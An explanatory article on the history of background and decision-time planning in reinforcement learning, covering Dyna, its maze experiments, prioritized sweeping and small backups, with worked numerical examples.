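# Background planning and decision-time planning: the history of a distinction in reinforcement learning

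## Models, values and the two times at which an agent can plan

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Some agents also have a model of their surroundings, which lets them predict what an action would lead to without taking it. An agent can plan with its model at two different times. In background planning, it uses the model to simulate situations and improve its behaviour across many of them. In decision-time planning, it waits until it is in a particular situation and then uses the model to work out what to do there. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses both names and defines the terms needed to explain them.

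### States, rewards and values

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it observes a state, which is the information it has about its situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is either a high or a low battery, and it can search, wait for someone to bring a can, or (on a low battery) recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely and sometimes doesn't, so the environment has to be described with probabilities. The probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ with reward r is written p(s′, r | s, a). This notation assumes that s includes everything about the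 past that affects the future.

The agent's objective is the return, meaning the total reward over the long run. Most formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 counts for 10 if it arrives on the next step, for 9 if it arrives one step later and for 8.1 if it arrives two steps later.

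A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Sutton and Barto set few limits on the form of this rule. It can be a lookup table or a procedure that runs a long search before choosing an action, so a policy can include planning.

A value function estimates the return to expect. The value of a state assumes that the agent starts there and follows some policy from then on; the value of an action in a state assumes that the agent takes that action first. Write q∗(s, a) for the value of taking a in s and choosing as well as possible ever after. These best values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

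q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ maxₐ′ q∗(s′, a′) ]

The sum is over every next state s′ and reward r that could follow. The brackets contain the reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state. Because the value of each action depends on the values of the actions one step later, a change in one value can require changes in the values of all the actions that lead to it. An agent that knew q∗ could act optimally without looking ahead, by choosing the action with the largest value in each state.

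In principle one could solve the equation for every state and action together. That takes exact knowledge of p and a great deal of computing. For backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, Sutton and Barto put the time at thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. Most agents make do with estimates. Write Q(s, a) for the agent's current estimate of q∗(s, a). Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects the estimate after each step the agent takes:

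Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r and s′ are the reward and the state that actually followed. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new figure, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). Suppose the old estimate is 6, the reward is 0 and the best stored value in the next state is 10. With γ = 0.9, the new figure is 9. A step size of 0.5 moves the estimate to 7.5, and a step size of 1 moves it to 9. This kind of revision is called an update, or backup. If the agent keeps updating every pair of state and action, and lowers α in a suitable way, Q converges to q∗.

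### What a model adds

A model is anything an agent can use to predict the next state and reward that follow an action. Sutton and Barto distinguish models by their output, using the sum of a dozen dice as an example. A distribution model gives every possible total, from 12 to 72, along with its probability. A sample model produces one total, drawn according to those probabilities. Writing a program that rolls twelve dice is easier than working out the 61 probabilities, and in many applications sample models are much easier to obtain. A distribution model can always generate samples too. McGill University's *Model-Based RL*, a set of lecture slides, adds the expectation model, which predicts the average next state. Expectation models are easy to learn, but the average of two states, such as an open door and a shut one, may not be a real state, so in general the agent can't feed the prediction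 back into the model to look a second step ahead.

A model produces simulated experience in the form of states and rewards. The Q-learning update works on it just as it works on real experience, because the formula does not depend on where r and s′ came from. With a distribution model, the agent can also compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using Q in place of q∗. This is called an expected update, and if b next states are possible, it takes roughly b times as much computation as an update from one sample. If only one next state is possible and the step size is 1, the two updates give the same result.

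Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. Methods that plan are called model-based, and those that learn only from real experience are called model-free. Model-based agents often reach a better policy from limited experience, but model-free agents are simpler and can't be misled by a faulty model. An agent's behaviour doesn't always reveal which kind it is. For example, the tic-tac-toe player in their textbook learns its values by playing, and against a short-sighted opponent it learns to set traps several moves deep, although it has no model of the opponent and never searches through sequences of moves.

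### Planning for many states, planning for one

Both kinds of planning use a model to compute values, but they differ in their output. A background planner improves a policy or value function that covers many states, without focusing on the agent's next action. When the agent has to act, it uses the policy or value function already computed. A decision-time planner starts once the agent knows its current state, and it outputs one action for that state. It starts again in the next state and typically discards the values it computed for the previous one.

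Background planning is computation for the many states an agent might meet, and decision-time planning is computation for the state it is in. Background planning can happen before the agent acts or while it is acting. Dynamic programming, the classical method of sweeping through all the states with a distribution model, can compute an entire policy before the agent's first move. Dyna, an architecture that mixes learning with planning, makes simulated updates after each real step for as long as the agent runs. Decision-time planning can also happen during training, since an agent can search before every move it makes there.

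### Three states and a changed reward

An agent is in state A, with a discount factor of 0.9. Going left leads to B and going right leads to C, and neither move gives a reward. In B, one action gives a reward of 4 and another gives 10. In C, the only action gives 5. All three of these actions end the episode. The agent has learned these transitions and rewards, and its stored action values are correct: 4 and 10 in B, and 5 in C. At A, the stored values are 0.9 × 10 = 9 for left and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for right, so the agent goes left.

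Now the agent updates its model to change the reward from 10 to 1, perhaps because it was shown the new reward without walking there from A. Its stored values do not change.

A decision-time planner at A uses the model to follow each move to the end of the episode. Left leads to B, where the best reward is now 4, so left is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Right is worth 4.5. The agent goes right at once and earns 5.

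With background planning, the agent acts from its table, which still holds 9 for left and 4.5 for right. It keeps going left until the planner has made two updates in the correct order. The first updates the altered action in B and replaces its value of 10 with 1 (a step size of 1 is enough because the example is deterministic). The second updates left at A, whose value falls from 9 to 3.6 because the largest value in B is now 4. In the reverse order, the update at A changes nothing, because it uses the old value of 10 in B and gives 9 again.

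| Updates so far | Left at A | Right at A | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4.5 | Left, then the action that used to pay 10 | 1 |
| A only | 9 | 4.5 | Left, then the action that used to pay 10 | 1 |
| B only | 9 | 4.5 | Left, then the action that pays 4 | 4 |
| B, then A | 3.6 | 4.5 | Right | 5 |

How long the background planner takes depends on which updates it makes. If it draws one of the example's five state-action pairs at random each time, it needs five draws on average to reach the altered action in B, and then five more to reach left at A. A smaller step size slows it further. With a step size of 0.5, the value of the altered action in B has to fall from 10 to 5.5 to 3.25, and the value of left at A from 9 to 6.3 to 4.95 to 4.275, before right has the higher value. This takes five well-chosen updates instead of two. The agent loses no reward if the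 planner finishes before the next visit to A.

A decision-time planner, by contrast, does its planning afresh at every move. In this tiny problem it uses the model five times to choose an action at A. With ten actions in each state and a search six steps deep, it would need more than a million predictions to choose one action, even in a deterministic environment. It repeats the whole computation the next time it reaches A, whereas the background planner, once it has made its two updates, only has to compare two stored numbers. Sutton and Barto therefore recommend decision-time planning when the agent does not have to act quickly, as in chess, where a program may have seconds or minutes for a move. They favour background planning when the agent must react fast.

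The demands on memory differ too. The background planner keeps a value for every pair the agent may meet. That is five numbers here, but in chess there are far too many positions for a table, and a program has to approximate. A search from the current position needs room only for the positions it reaches, which may still number in the millions, and it can clear them once it has chosen a move. (Both planners also have to store the model.)

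Decision-time planning avoids stale values only as far as it searches. In the example, the planner that went right had looked ahead to the end of the episode. A planner that looks only one step ahead from A and uses the stored values in B computes 0.9 × 10 = 9 and goes left, like the background planner. In large problems a search usually has to stop before the end and use stored values at its edge, so its estimates include any errors in those values.

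Neither planner can do better than its model. If the model still predicted a reward of 10 in B, both planners would go left, but the agent would then reach B and discover the error. An error can last much longer when the model underestimates a reward. If the reward in C rose from 5 to 50 and the model missed the change, both planners would keep choosing B, where the agent would observe nothing that could correct the model.

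The two kinds of planning can also be combined. If a decision-time planner stores the 3.6 in the table instead of discarding it, the next visit to A needs only a lookup. Sutton and Barto suggest this sort of mixture, with planning focused on the current state and the results kept in case the agent returns to it.

For comparison, an agent with no model learns of the change only by experiencing it. On its first run after the change, it goes left, takes the altered action and earns 1, which corrects the value in B but leaves the 9 at A unchanged. On the second run it goes left again. When it reaches B, the value at A falls to 3.6, and it then collects the 4. It doesn't go right until the third run.

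Sutton and Barto describe a similar case, in which the reward in a maze's best goal box drops from 4 to 1 while a rat is in it. A rat with a model can change its route on the next run, while a rat with only stored values may need many more runs to do so. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson ran a similar experiment on real rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then withdrew the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected one group with a poison that causes nausea, until those rats no longer ate the pellets. A day later they returned the lever, which now delivered nothing. The injected rats pressed it significantly less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them sick. When Adams ran a similar experiment in 1982 with rats that had made 500 rewarded presses instead of 100, the poison had little effect on their pressing, as if long practice had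 turned it into a habit.

According to Sutton and Barto, model-based planning is the widely accepted explanation of the 1981 result, though not every psychologist agrees. Even if it is right, the experiment doesn't show when the rats planned. They may have worked out the consequences at the lever, or they may have revised their stored values at some point during the day in between and acted on those.

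## Dyna and learning from imagined experience

Dyna is an architecture that Richard Sutton, then a researcher at GTE Laboratories, published in a group of papers in 1990 and 1991. A Dyna agent learns a model of its world while it acts, and between actions it uses the model to practise in situations it isn't currently in. Adams and Dickinson's rats did roughly the same if they revised their stored values during the day away from the lever. The textbook calls Dyna's method background planning, but that term came later, and one of the phrases Sutton used in 1990 now sounds like its opposite.

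### Planners, reactive systems and learned models

Before an agent acts, a classical AI planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal, using a description of what each action does. The search can take a long time because the planner has to check early steps against the requirements of later ones, and the plan may fail if the description is wrong.

Reactive systems map each situation directly to a response without deliberation. A well-known example is the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks developed for robots in the 1980s. According to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), this architecture showed that several simple reactions can combine into complex behaviour, although purely reactive systems are rare.

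*Agents That Plan*, a chapter of an AI textbook, lists the designer, learning and evolution as possible sources of an agent's reactions. A planner can also produce them by working out the right response to every situation in advance. AI researchers of the time called the result a universal plan. An agent can execute such a plan quickly, and the plan still applies when an action has an unexpected result, but it can be very large and take a lot of computation to generate.

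In a 1990 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, Sutton related Dyna to universal plans, which specify a response for every situation. A Dyna agent also ends up with one for every situation, but it starts with poor responses and improves them while running, partly by trial and error and partly by planning with a model it has learned.

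Few of these ingredients were new. Sutton credited Paul Werbos with arguing in 1987 for AI systems that approximate dynamic programming. He also cited earlier work that had added a world model to a reinforcement learner, including his own with Barto in 1981, that of Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986, and that of Whitehead and Ballard in 1989.

In another of these precursors, *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks*, Sutton and Pinette (1985) let a small neural network wander through a simulated maze without any reward. The network learned to predict how often it would soon visit each place. When Sutton and Pinette then introduced a reward, a learner with this model solved the maze much more quickly than one that had not explored first. They based the experiment on studies of latent learning, in which animals learn their way around without reward and show what they have learned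 only once a reward appears. They traced the idea that thinking is largely the use of an internal model to writers such as Kenneth Craik (1943) and Daniel Dennett (1978). But they paid little attention to how a network should best use its model, and their network explored first and earned rewards afterwards. Dyna included a method for using the model, and it could act, learn and plan over the same period.

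### One real step, K imagined ones

In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), Sutton set out a generic version of the loop, which the agent repeats for as long as it runs:

1. The agent observes its state and picks an action by consulting its current policy, as a reactive system would.
2. It observes the reward and the new state.
3. It applies a reinforcement learning update to this experience.
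4. It uses the same experience to correct its model.
5. It repeats the following K times: choose a hypothetical state and action, have the model predict the reward and next state, and apply the reinforcement learning update from step 3 to the prediction.

With K = 10, the agent makes eleven updates for each real step, ten of them on simulated experience. With K = 0, it is an ordinary trial-and-error learner (it still learns a model but never uses it). A larger K lets the agent learn more from each real step, but requires more computation and makes the agent rely more on the model.

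Dyna's loop can use any of several reinforcement learning methods for its updates, and its model can be a table of counts or something more elaborate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes Dyna's longevity to this flexibility, since later researchers have put Gaussian processes and several kinds of neural network into the same loop. The survey describes the simulated steps as draws from state-action pairs the agent has already visited, but some of Sutton's 1990 systems could also simulate actions they had never tried, which they needed to do to find new routes in a changed maze.

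### Deep searches out of shallow ones

Sutton argued that the simulated updates amount to planning even though each looks only one step ahead. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, a summary of his results for the 1990 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), he wrote that a long series of one-step searches ultimately produces the same result as a conventional search of any depth. He called this idea relaxation planning.

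It works because each search starts from the stored results of earlier ones. The stored values should come to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, written here for states instead of actions:

V(s) = maxₐ E[ r + γV(s′) ]

E is the expected value over the possible outcomes of action a. Sutton printed the equals sign in quotation marks because the equation is a goal the agent may not have reached yet. Whenever the two sides differ, the agent moves the left side towards the right.

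Take a corridor of four states, numbered 1 to 4, with a goal just past state 4. Entering the goal pays 1 and ends the episode, every other move pays nothing, and γ is 0.9. All the stored values begin at 0. An agent that searches from state 1 has to look four moves ahead before it finds the reward. An agent that updates the states one at a time, starting next to the goal, never looks more than one move ahead:

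| Update | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| State 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After four updates, state 1 has the value that the four-move search would have found, and the other states have correct values too. If the agent instead sweeps from state 1 to state 4, each sweep carries the reward back by only one state, so it needs four sweeps, or 16 updates. Choosing states at random also takes 16 updates on average.

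Sutton pointed out that this kind of planning considers single actions, never whole sequences. In a maze with four possible moves and a 14-step route, there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, sequences of that length, though a good search program would skip most of them because they revisit the same places. Uncertain outcomes increase the number further. The agent can also interrupt relaxation planning and resume it at any time, and the policy is available throughout, although it may still be bad.

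The equivalence with deep search holds in the limit. The theory Sutton relied on guarantees correct values when the agent stores them in a table, and he noted that it did not directly apply to neural networks and other approximations. The values are also correct only for the model, which may be wrong about the world. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2012) similarly states that, under various conditions, learning from imaginary experience gives exactly the results of dynamic programming as the amount of that experience goes to infinity.

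### Dyna-AHC and Dyna-Q

Sutton tested the idea in two systems that differ in what they store. Dyna-AHC builds on the adaptive heuristic critic, a method that he had developed with Barto and Anderson in the early 1980s. It keeps a value for each state and, separately, a policy that records how strongly the agent tends towards each action. After every experience, real or hypothetical, it computes an error:

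r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the stored value of s is 0.5, the move pays nothing and the next state is worth 0.9, then with γ = 0.9 the error is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. The move turned out better than expected, so Dyna-AHC raises V(s) and strengthens its tendency to make that move in that state. A negative error has the opposite effect. The values describe how well the agent does under its current policy, and they approach the best possible values only as the policy improves. In dynamic programming this alternation has the name policy iteration, and in the ICML paper Sutton called the system Dyna-PI. (The old name survives on one of the graphs in the NIPS paper.)

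Dyna-Q uses Watkins's Q-learning, so it stores and updates a single table with a value for each action in each state. It has no separate policy and instead takes the action with the largest stored value. In the ICML paper, Sutton called Dyna-Q's data structures less familiar than those of the other system but arguably simpler to use.

The systems also choose hypothetical actions differently. Dyna-AHC draws them from its own policy, so it mostly simulates actions it already tends to take, while the Dyna-Q systems in Sutton's experiments chose them at random.

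### The 6-by-9 maze

The NIPS paper's first experiment used Dyna-AHC in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with barriers on some squares. The agent could move up, down, left or right, and a move into a barrier or off the grid left it where it was. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and returned the agent to the start. All other moves gave a reward of 0. The agent began with no knowledge of the layout or the goal.

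Sutton compared 0, 10 and 100 hypothetical experiences per real one, averaging each setting over 100 runs. Trips became much shorter with practice even without hypothetical experiences, but they shortened far faster with 10 or 100. With 100, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip and was following it.

He then examined the policies halfway through the second trip. On the first trip, every stored value is 0 until the agent reaches the goal, so planning has no effect until then and all the agents learn only the last step. Without planning, each further trip adds one step to the learned route. With 100 planning steps per move, the agent spreads the value of the goal backwards through the maze during the second trip. Halfway through that trip, it already had good moves for a large area around the goal, and by the end its policy would reach almost back to the start.

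The comparison counts only trips through the maze, and by that measure planning is far better. It leaves out computation, though, and the agent with 100 planning steps makes 101 updates per real step, while the agent with none makes one. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) reports both measures for a different task, on which Dyna needed about a tenth as much real experience as Q-learning to reach an optimal policy, but about six times as much computation. The extra computation is worthwhile for a robot, whose real steps are slow, but not when real experience is as easy to get as simulated experience.

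### Blocked paths and shortcuts

Sutton ran two more experiments to find out what happens when a learned model goes out of date. All the agents made 10 planning steps per real step. In the first experiment, the maze had a short path to the goal for 1,000 time steps. Sutton then blocked that path, opened a longer one, and ran the agents for another 2,000 steps. He averaged the results over 50 runs.

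Dyna-AHC earned almost no reward after the change, while the Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. When a Dyna-Q agent walks into the new barrier, it stays where it is and receives no reward, and its model records this. Q-learning updates then gradually lower the value of the blocked move, and planning spreads this reduction back along the old route until other moves have higher values. A plausible cause of Dyna-AHC's failure is that 1,000 steps of practice had made its policy so one-sided that it hardly ever tried another direction, either in the maze or in its imagined experience.

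In the second experiment, the agents spent 3,000 steps in a maze with only a long path, and then Sutton opened a shortcut while leaving the long path intact. This change is harder to detect than a blocked path, which an agent discovers by walking into it. An agent whose usual route still works has no reason to visit the place where the shortcut has appeared, so its model stays wrong.

To deal with this, Sutton gave one version of Dyna-Q, named Dyna-Q+, an exploration bonus. For each state and action, the agent counts the time steps n since it last tried that action there in reality. It then adds a term to the Q-learning update:

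Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + ε√n + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The constant ε sets the strength of the bonus. If ε is 0.001, an action that the agent last tried 100 steps ago gets a bonus of 0.01, and one it last tried 2,500 steps ago gets 0.05. Trying the action resets the count.

Much of the bonus's effect depends on planning. Dyna-Q can imagine actions it has never tried, and its model initially predicts that such an action gives no reward and leaves the agent in place. Only the bonus makes the action attractive, and planning passes the bonus back from state to state like any other reward. An agent can therefore head for an action many steps away simply because it hasn't tried that action for a long time.

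Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. It had also learned the original long route faster than the other two systems. But the bonus makes an agent keep rechecking its world, so it sometimes makes moves it has reason to think are worse, and Dyna-Q+ received slightly less reward than the others during the first 3,000 steps. Sutton wrote that Dyna-Q+ would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q in a world that never changes. He suggested that a second learning process might adjust ε to suit how changeable the environment is.

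### "Execution-time planning"

In the abstracts of both 1990 papers, Sutton wrote that Dyna combines trial-and-error learning with "execution-time planning". This does not mean what is now called decision-time planning. The abstract of the 1991 paper describes execution in Dyna as fully reactive, in the sense that "no planning intervenes between perception and action".

The two descriptions are consistent because they refer to different spans of time. In 1990, "execution time" meant the whole period when the agent is running, as opposed to the time before it starts. Sutton recommends dynamic programming in his NIPS paper partly because it suits incremental planning "at execution time", meaning that the agent can plan a little at a time as it runs. The 1991 phrase refers to one moment within that period, between observing a state and responding to it.

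On its 500th step in the maze, a Dyna-Q agent with K = 10 observes its square, compares the four values stored for that square and moves up. It then updates the value of that move, corrects its model and makes ten simulated updates, most of them for squares elsewhere in the maze. All ten simulated updates happen at execution time, but none helped the agent choose to move up, because it had already moved. One of them may change a stored value that the agent will use on step 501 or step 900, but the agent didn't select the update for that step.

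Sutton did not mean that planning takes no time. On an ordinary computer, the ten updates take up part of each time step, and if K is large, the agent has to wait for them before it can observe its next state. According to Sutton and Szepesvári's paper, planning, acting and learning would ideally all run continually without waiting for each other, but in practice they share each time step in proportions that depend on the available resources and the required response time. Dyna guarantees that the agent can choose an action after an observation without planning first. If planning is slow, the agent's reactions are worse, but it can look them up as quickly as before.

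The 1991 paper also contains a figure that comes closer than either phrase to the modern distinction. It compares three arrangements. In conventional planning, the planner comes between perception and action. In a reactive system, perception leads directly to action, with no planner. Dyna keeps this direct connection, while a planner working alongside it gradually improves the reactions by compiling the results of planning into them.

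In today's terms, the planner in Dyna does background planning. Conventional planning corresponds more loosely to decision-time planning, because a classical planner typically produced a whole sequence of actions and then carried it out instead of planning afresh at every move. (A later system, Dyna-2, adds a search from the current state to the Dyna loop.)

### The price in memory

Sutton acknowledged in the 1991 paper that his method trades memory for search. The maze has at most 54 squares and four moves, so Dyna-Q needs at most 216 numbers. For larger problems, the agent has to generalise from practised situations to new ones, which requires supervised learning. In *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1991) called the abilities of supervised learning methods "a significant limitation" of the approach.

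The NIPS paper lists other limits. The state spaces were small, the agent always knew exactly where it was, and the tasks had fixed goals. Sutton also wrote that his agents used "a trivial form of search control". Search control was his term for how an agent chooses its hypothetical experiences, and his agents chose theirs at random.

Choosing simulated experiences at random wastes most of the planning early on. When a Dyna-Q agent has just reached the goal for the first time, only one of its stored values is above 0, the one for the move that took it there. Only updates for moves that lead into the square it made that move from can spread this value, and there are at most four such moves. Repeating the move into the goal can also change a stored value. All the other updates, out of up to 216, would replace a 0 with a 0. Sutton regarded this as a limit of his experiments and not of Dyna,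 since an agent using the same loop could choose its imagined experiences more carefully.

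## Prioritized sweeping and the choice of what to update

Two pairs of researchers soon found a better way for a Dyna agent to choose its simulated experiences than picking them at random. The agent keeps a list of the updates likely to change a value the most and does those first. Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson, at MIT, outlined their method in the 1992 conference paper *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning* and published a fuller account in the journal article *Prioritized Sweeping* (1993). Jing Peng and Ronald Williams, at Northeastern University, developed theirs as an improvement to Dyna.

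### A queue of states

Moore and Atkeson's agent learns its model by counting. If it has been in state i 20 times and has gone from there to state j 5 times, it estimates the probability of that transition as 0.25. For each state it also keeps a list of predecessors, which are the states from which it has arrived there. After each real step, the agent does the following:

1. It corrects the transition estimates for the state it has just left and puts that state at the top of a priority queue, a list sorted by urgency.
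2. It takes the top state off the queue and recomputes its value from all the successors it has observed, weighted by their estimated probabilities. (This is an expected update.)
3. It measures how much the value has changed.
4. For each predecessor, it multiplies the size of that change by the estimated probability of moving from the predecessor to the updated state. The product is the predecessor's priority. A predecessor that isn't on the queue joins it, and one that is already there with a lower priority moves up.
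5. It goes back to step 2, until it has made a preset number of updates or the queue is empty.

If a state's value changes by 6, a predecessor that always leads to it gets a priority of 6, and one that leads to it a quarter of the time gets 1.5. A surprising observation therefore starts a wave of updates that spreads backwards from where it happened. After an unsurprising one, the value in step 2 hardly changes, and the agent continues with the updates left over from earlier.

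The model could in principle need a lot of memory, since 10,000 states allow 100 million possible transitions. But the agent stores only the transitions it has observed, and Moore and Atkeson argued that many physical systems would reach the end of their working lives before filling the memory.

### Two updates for a changed reward

In the example with states A, B and C, the reward for one action in B drops from 10 to 1 while the stored values stay as they were. Sutton and Barto give a version of prioritized sweeping for deterministic environments that suits it. The queue holds pairs of state and action, and the priority of a pair is the gap between its stored value and the value that the model now implies. Suppose that the agent puts the altered action on the queue when it changes its model, and that the step size is 1:

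| Updates so far | Altered action in B | Left at A | On the queue (priority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | Altered action in B (9) |
| Altered action in B | 1 | 9 | Left at A (5.4) |
| Left at A | 1 | 3.6 | Nothing |

The first priority is 9, the difference between 10 and 1. The second is 5.4, because the value of left at A falls from 9 to 3.6. The agent now goes right at A. No state leads to A, so the queue is empty after the second update. A planner that draws pairs at random needs ten draws on average to make the same two updates.

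Moore and Atkeson's own rule gives a slightly different priority. Their queue holds whole states, and when the value of B falls from 10 to 4, A enters with a priority of 6 because their formula leaves out the discount factor. The planner still finishes after updating two states.

The queue also keeps the planner from propagating changes that don't affect a state's best value. If the other reward in B had dropped from 4 to 3, that action would have entered the queue with a priority of 1, but its update would have left the best value in B at 10, so nothing would have changed at A and the planner would have stopped. Brea's *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (2017) gives the general rule that a change in an action's value affects earlier states only if that action was the best one in its state before the change or is the best one after it.

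With a smaller step size of 0.5, the first update would leave the value of the altered action at 5.5, and the second would leave the value of left at A at 6.975. The queue would then be empty, because each update adds only predecessors to it, and the agent would still go left. Moore and Atkeson avoid this problem by recomputing each value from the model, with no step size.

### The 500-state problem

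Moore and Atkeson first tested the method on a prediction problem, in which the agent chooses no actions. Each of 500 states led at random to an average of five neighbouring states. Sixteen states were absorbing, meaning that the process stopped there, and each was either white or black. The task was to estimate, for every state, the probability of ending in a white state.

They compared three methods. Temporal differencing (TD) makes one small correction per observation and keeps no model, much as Q-learning does. The classical method builds a model and solves the equations for all the states again after every observation. Prioritized sweeping builds the same model but makes only the most urgent updates. The table gives the average error over ten randomly generated problems:

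| | TD | Classical | Prioritized sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100,000 observations | 0.40 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| After 300 seconds | 0.079 | 0.23 | 0.021 |

Prioritized sweeping matched the classical method when both had the same data, and beat both the classical method and temporal-difference learning (TD) when all three had the same time. The equal-time result depends on how fast the data arrive. In a single run that Moore and Atkeson graphed, TD processed 250,000 observations in 300 seconds and the classical method only 1,000. A simulator can supply more than 800 observations a second, but a robot usually can't, so the equal-data comparison is the better guide for robots. In that comparison, prioritized sweeping's only advantage over the classical method was that it needed far less computation.

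### Mazes and a rod

For problems with actions, Moore and Atkeson added an exploration rule called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which leads the agent to try rarely tried actions by treating them as if they yielded high rewards. They compared prioritized sweeping with carefully tuned versions of Q-learning and Dyna, and with a Dyna agent that used their own exploration rule. The last comparison is the most informative because the two agents differ mainly in how they choose updates.

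In the mazes, the goal paid 100, every other move paid nothing, and γ was 0.99. Both agents could process ten states per real step. Moore and Atkeson counted the observations each agent needed before 98% of its later decisions were optimal:

| States in the maze | Optimistic Dyna | Prioritized sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 300 | 150 |
| 117 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 605 | 21,000 | 6,000 |
| 4,528 | 245,000 | 59,000 |

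Prioritized sweeping was slower than optimistic Dyna in the 117-state maze, but in the largest maze it needed about a quarter as many observations. The gap was smaller when Moore and Atkeson randomly corrupted half of the agents' moves in the 4,528-state maze. Optimistic Dyna then took 310,000 steps and prioritized sweeping took 200,000. One likely reason is that both agents need many observations to estimate the transition probabilities in a noisy maze, whatever order they plan in.

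The hardest task was to steer a rod, which could slide and rotate, through a cluttered space with about 15,000 possible states. Q-learning and the ordinary Dyna agent didn't get a quarter of the way to the goal within 200,000 steps. Their failure was due more to exploration than to planning, since optimistic Dyna solved the task. With 100 updates per step, optimistic Dyna took 55,000 steps and 1,500 seconds, while prioritized sweeping took 14,000 steps and 330 seconds.

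Moore and Atkeson then raised the limit to 2,000 updates per step. Optimistic Dyna improved to 21,000 steps, but its running time almost doubled. Prioritized sweeping improved only to 13,500 steps and took no extra time. Moore and Atkeson concluded that 100 well-chosen updates had already gained nearly all the benefit available from the model. They conjectured that solving the whole problem after every step, which would have taken days, would do little better.

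A survey from 1996 reports a similar result on the task for which it had compared Dyna with Q-learning. According to Kaelbling (1996), in *Prioritized Sweeping / Queue-Dyna*, prioritized sweeping found the optimal policy with about half of Dyna's real steps and a third of its computation. That is about a twentieth of the real experience Q-learning needed, for twice the computation. (Moore was one of the survey's authors.)

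### Peng and Williams's queue

Peng and Williams (1993), in *Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework*, presented their work as strategies for making Dyna systems more efficient. They worked independently of Moore and Atkeson, though Moore and Atkeson's conference paper already cites a 1992 report by Peng and Williams and calls its algorithm "Dyna-Q-queue".

Their version for environments with chance outcomes queues smaller items, each consisting of a state, an action and one possible next state. An update adjusts the action's value to account for that one outcome. This takes less computation than recomputing a state's value from all its actions and outcomes, but it also changes less.

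Sutton and Barto's textbook adapts one of Peng and Williams's experiments, a series of mazes with the same layout at resolutions from 47 to 6,016 states. Dyna-Q and the queue-based agent each made at most five updates per real step, and the queue-based agent needed far fewer updates to find the optimal route. Sutton and Barto write that the usual gain on maze tasks is a factor of 5 to 10.

### Small backups

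Twenty years later, van Seijen and Sutton (2013), in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups*, found a cheaper way to make the same kind of adjustment. A full update of an action's value adds up a term for every possible next state, even if only one of them has changed. Their small backup replaces only the outdated term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + γ P(s′ | s, a) [ V(s′) − U(s′) ]

P(s′ | s, a) is the estimated probability of reaching s′, V(s′) is its current value, and U(s′) is the value the agent used for s′ the last time it updated this action. Suppose an action leads to any of 15 squares with equal probability, and the value of one square falls from 10 to 4. With γ = 0.9, the small backup lowers the action's value by 0.9 × 1/15 × 6 = 0.36. A full update would add up 15 terms to get the same result. But small backups require the agent to store the old values, which takes about as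 much memory as the model itself.

A small backup uses one next state, like a sample update, but it weights that state by its probability, so it needs no step size. Small backups also suit a planner that favours some updates over others. If an agent repeats the sample update for one outcome more often than the rest, its values drift as if that outcome were more likely than it is. Repeating a small backup has no effect, because U(s′) already equals V(s′).

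A small backup takes about as much computation as a priority, so van Seijen and Sutton's planner updates all of a state's predecessors immediately instead of queueing them for a later update. In the A-B-C example, the planner takes B off the queue, lowers its value from 10 to 4, and lowers the value of left at A by 0.9 × 6, to 3.6, all in one pass through the loop instead of two.

They tested the three methods in a maze where each move could land the agent on any of up to 15 squares, averaging over 100 runs of 200 trips. With one pass per real step, the new method performed nearly as well as an agent that solved its whole model after every step, which took more than 400 times as long. The two older methods did not, and Peng and Williams's did considerably worse than Moore and Atkeson's because most of its updates carried a weight of only 1/15. The maze favoured small backups, though, because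 their advantage comes from updating many predecessors in each pass, and a state has fewer predecessors when moves are predictable.

### Priorities in recent agents

Researchers still use the queue when an agent's values and model fit in tables. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a Dyna agent that, after each real step, passes the size of its Q-learning error to the predecessors of the state it just left. It then performs up to K simulated updates on the states at the top of its queue.

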